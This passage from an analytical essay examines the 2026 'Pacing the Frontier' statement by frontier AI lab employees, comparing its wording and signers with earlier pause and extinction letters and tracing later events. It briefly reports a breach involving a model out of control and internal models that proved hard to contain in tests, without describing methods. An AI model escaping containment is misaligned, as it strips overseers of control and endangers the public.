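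He also objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because he thought that potential included wiping out humanity. He thought the phrase made AI sound like a good thing that needs a little extra care. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent breach, while some signers meant human extinction. Security measures and oversight seemed useless to him against machines that improve themselves. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

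Mowshowitz agreed with some of this. He found the opening too soft, and would have preferred "potential upside" to "potential". But he defended the ambiguity as deliberate and correct. He argued that asking for an option to "stop" would have lost many signatures, and that security measures are necessary even if they aren't enough. He thought the reference to work already under way was meant to make the request look like a continuation of White House policy. He believed no stronger text would have won as many important names.

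Nobody tested a stronger text on the same people, so Mowshowitz can't show how many signatures it would have lost. The earlier letters support him to some extent, since only 15 lab employees signed the call for a ban. But an official who reads the softer statement learns only that many lab staff are worried, not how worried they are or what they would accept. Soares's bridge example also appeals to engineers' professional pride, as some signers of the 2023 pause letter did in interviews. A lab employee might find the example more persuasive than a promise of benefits, or might resent the comparison.

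Advocates have disagreed in this way before. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter, writing in TIME that it understated the problem and asked for too little. Yet he and Soares both signed the one-sentence statement two months later. It was a blunt warning that asked for nothing, which they could accept even though they objected to weak requests.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a specific plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the proposal as a verified agreement between the United States and China under which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and in the open. The labs would disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that a rival would need to copy a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the plan, thought it worth recommending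 the right policy even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

The plan gives negotiators much more to work with than the employees' statement does, but also many more reasons to refuse. The two can also be complementary. After the employees' statement appeared, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that the world would slow down.

Dean Ball objected that the 2025 call for a ban didn't explain how a moratorium would work, the Center for AI Safety reported. He nonetheless signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which doesn't explain how pacing would work either but asks the government to help find out.

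### Why the wording can't take all the credit

Mowshowitz may be right that "pacing" was an inspired choice of word, but the signatures aren't enough to establish it, because too much else had changed since the earlier letters.

The organizers recruited different people. Anyone could sign the letters of March 2023 and October 2025, and their organizers wanted a broad public coalition. *Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of frontier AI companies, so its organizers had good reason to approach colleagues one by one. A scientist at a lab may also be more willing to appear on a list with her own chief scientist than on one with Steve Bannon, even if the two texts are identical.

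The technology had changed too. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote that the models did more of the work every month. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier and now only gave instructions. Self-improving AI had been a forecast in 2023, but by July 2026 these employees could see part of it in their own work. Some of them might have signed a much more forceful letter.

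The breach then gave employees a shared example of a model out of control, a week before they had to decide whether to sign. Only one of the 70 comments mentions it directly. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". This is only weak evidence that the breach mattered little, because people don't list everything that influenced them, and some may have thought it too obvious to mention.

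Some people signed more than once, which helps with the comparison. Krakovna and Kenton signed in March 2023, May 2023 and July 2026, so neither the wording nor recent events can have made much difference to them. Amodei, Schulman and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023 and the pacing statement in 2026, so they did not need the breach to convince them that AI could be dangerous. More likely, they signed the second statement because the request had become more acceptable, or because they now thought a slowdown might soon be necessary.

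The smaller request, the employers' approval, better AI and the breach would all tend to increase lab signatures in 2026, but the letters can't show how much each contributed. These differences give campaigners good reason to doubt that the 2026 text would have won a thousand lab signatures in 2023, or that a call for an immediate pause would have done so in 2026.

### From July to November 2026

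Others soon used the word "pacing" to ask for more than tools. On September 3, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They wanted the labs to negotiate the framework together, let outsiders verify it and keep to it until safety research had overtaken the development of more capable models.

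Campaigners who win support with a flexible word can't control how others use it later. In July, "pacing" meant something the government might prepare for, but five weeks later legislators were using it for something the labs should start doing. If the word's mildness attracted signers in July, some of them may have felt misled by the stronger demand.

Some signers also became more outspoken. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" on September 6. In a passage that Axios quotes, he called it "absurd" to race ahead regardless after grasping how much is at stake. But OpenAI was still speeding up AI research, and it announced the same day that it had built an automated research intern, one of its main goals.

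Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement in July, resigned on September 8. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI over the previous three years, and he accused them of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Fortune (2026) reported that two of his former colleagues publicly supported part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

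Hubinger had also signed in July, and he stayed. He and Coxon apparently agreed about the danger but not about what someone who believes in it should do. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, while Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. Convincing lab staff of the risk may therefore have little effect on how many of them keep building AI.

The Trump administration was harder to persuade. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. The employees hadn't asked for a pause, but his argument would also apply to any slowdown that China didn't join. Altman had told reporters in July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI, so the administration had at least heard the distinction between pacing and pausing.

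Officials had also been willing to delay particular models. Earlier that summer, Nolan reports, Anthropic had to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. The administration seems to have objected to a general slowdown that might help China, not to every delay. An advocate who wants its support would probably do better to argue from national security than from the interests of humanity.

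On November 24, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, some of which had proved hard to contain in tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but warned that keeping a model private doesn't by itself make it safe.

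The report didn't give the number of employees or describe how Axios found them, so "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. It also revealed a disagreement that the July statement had not resolved. Some employees thought engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.
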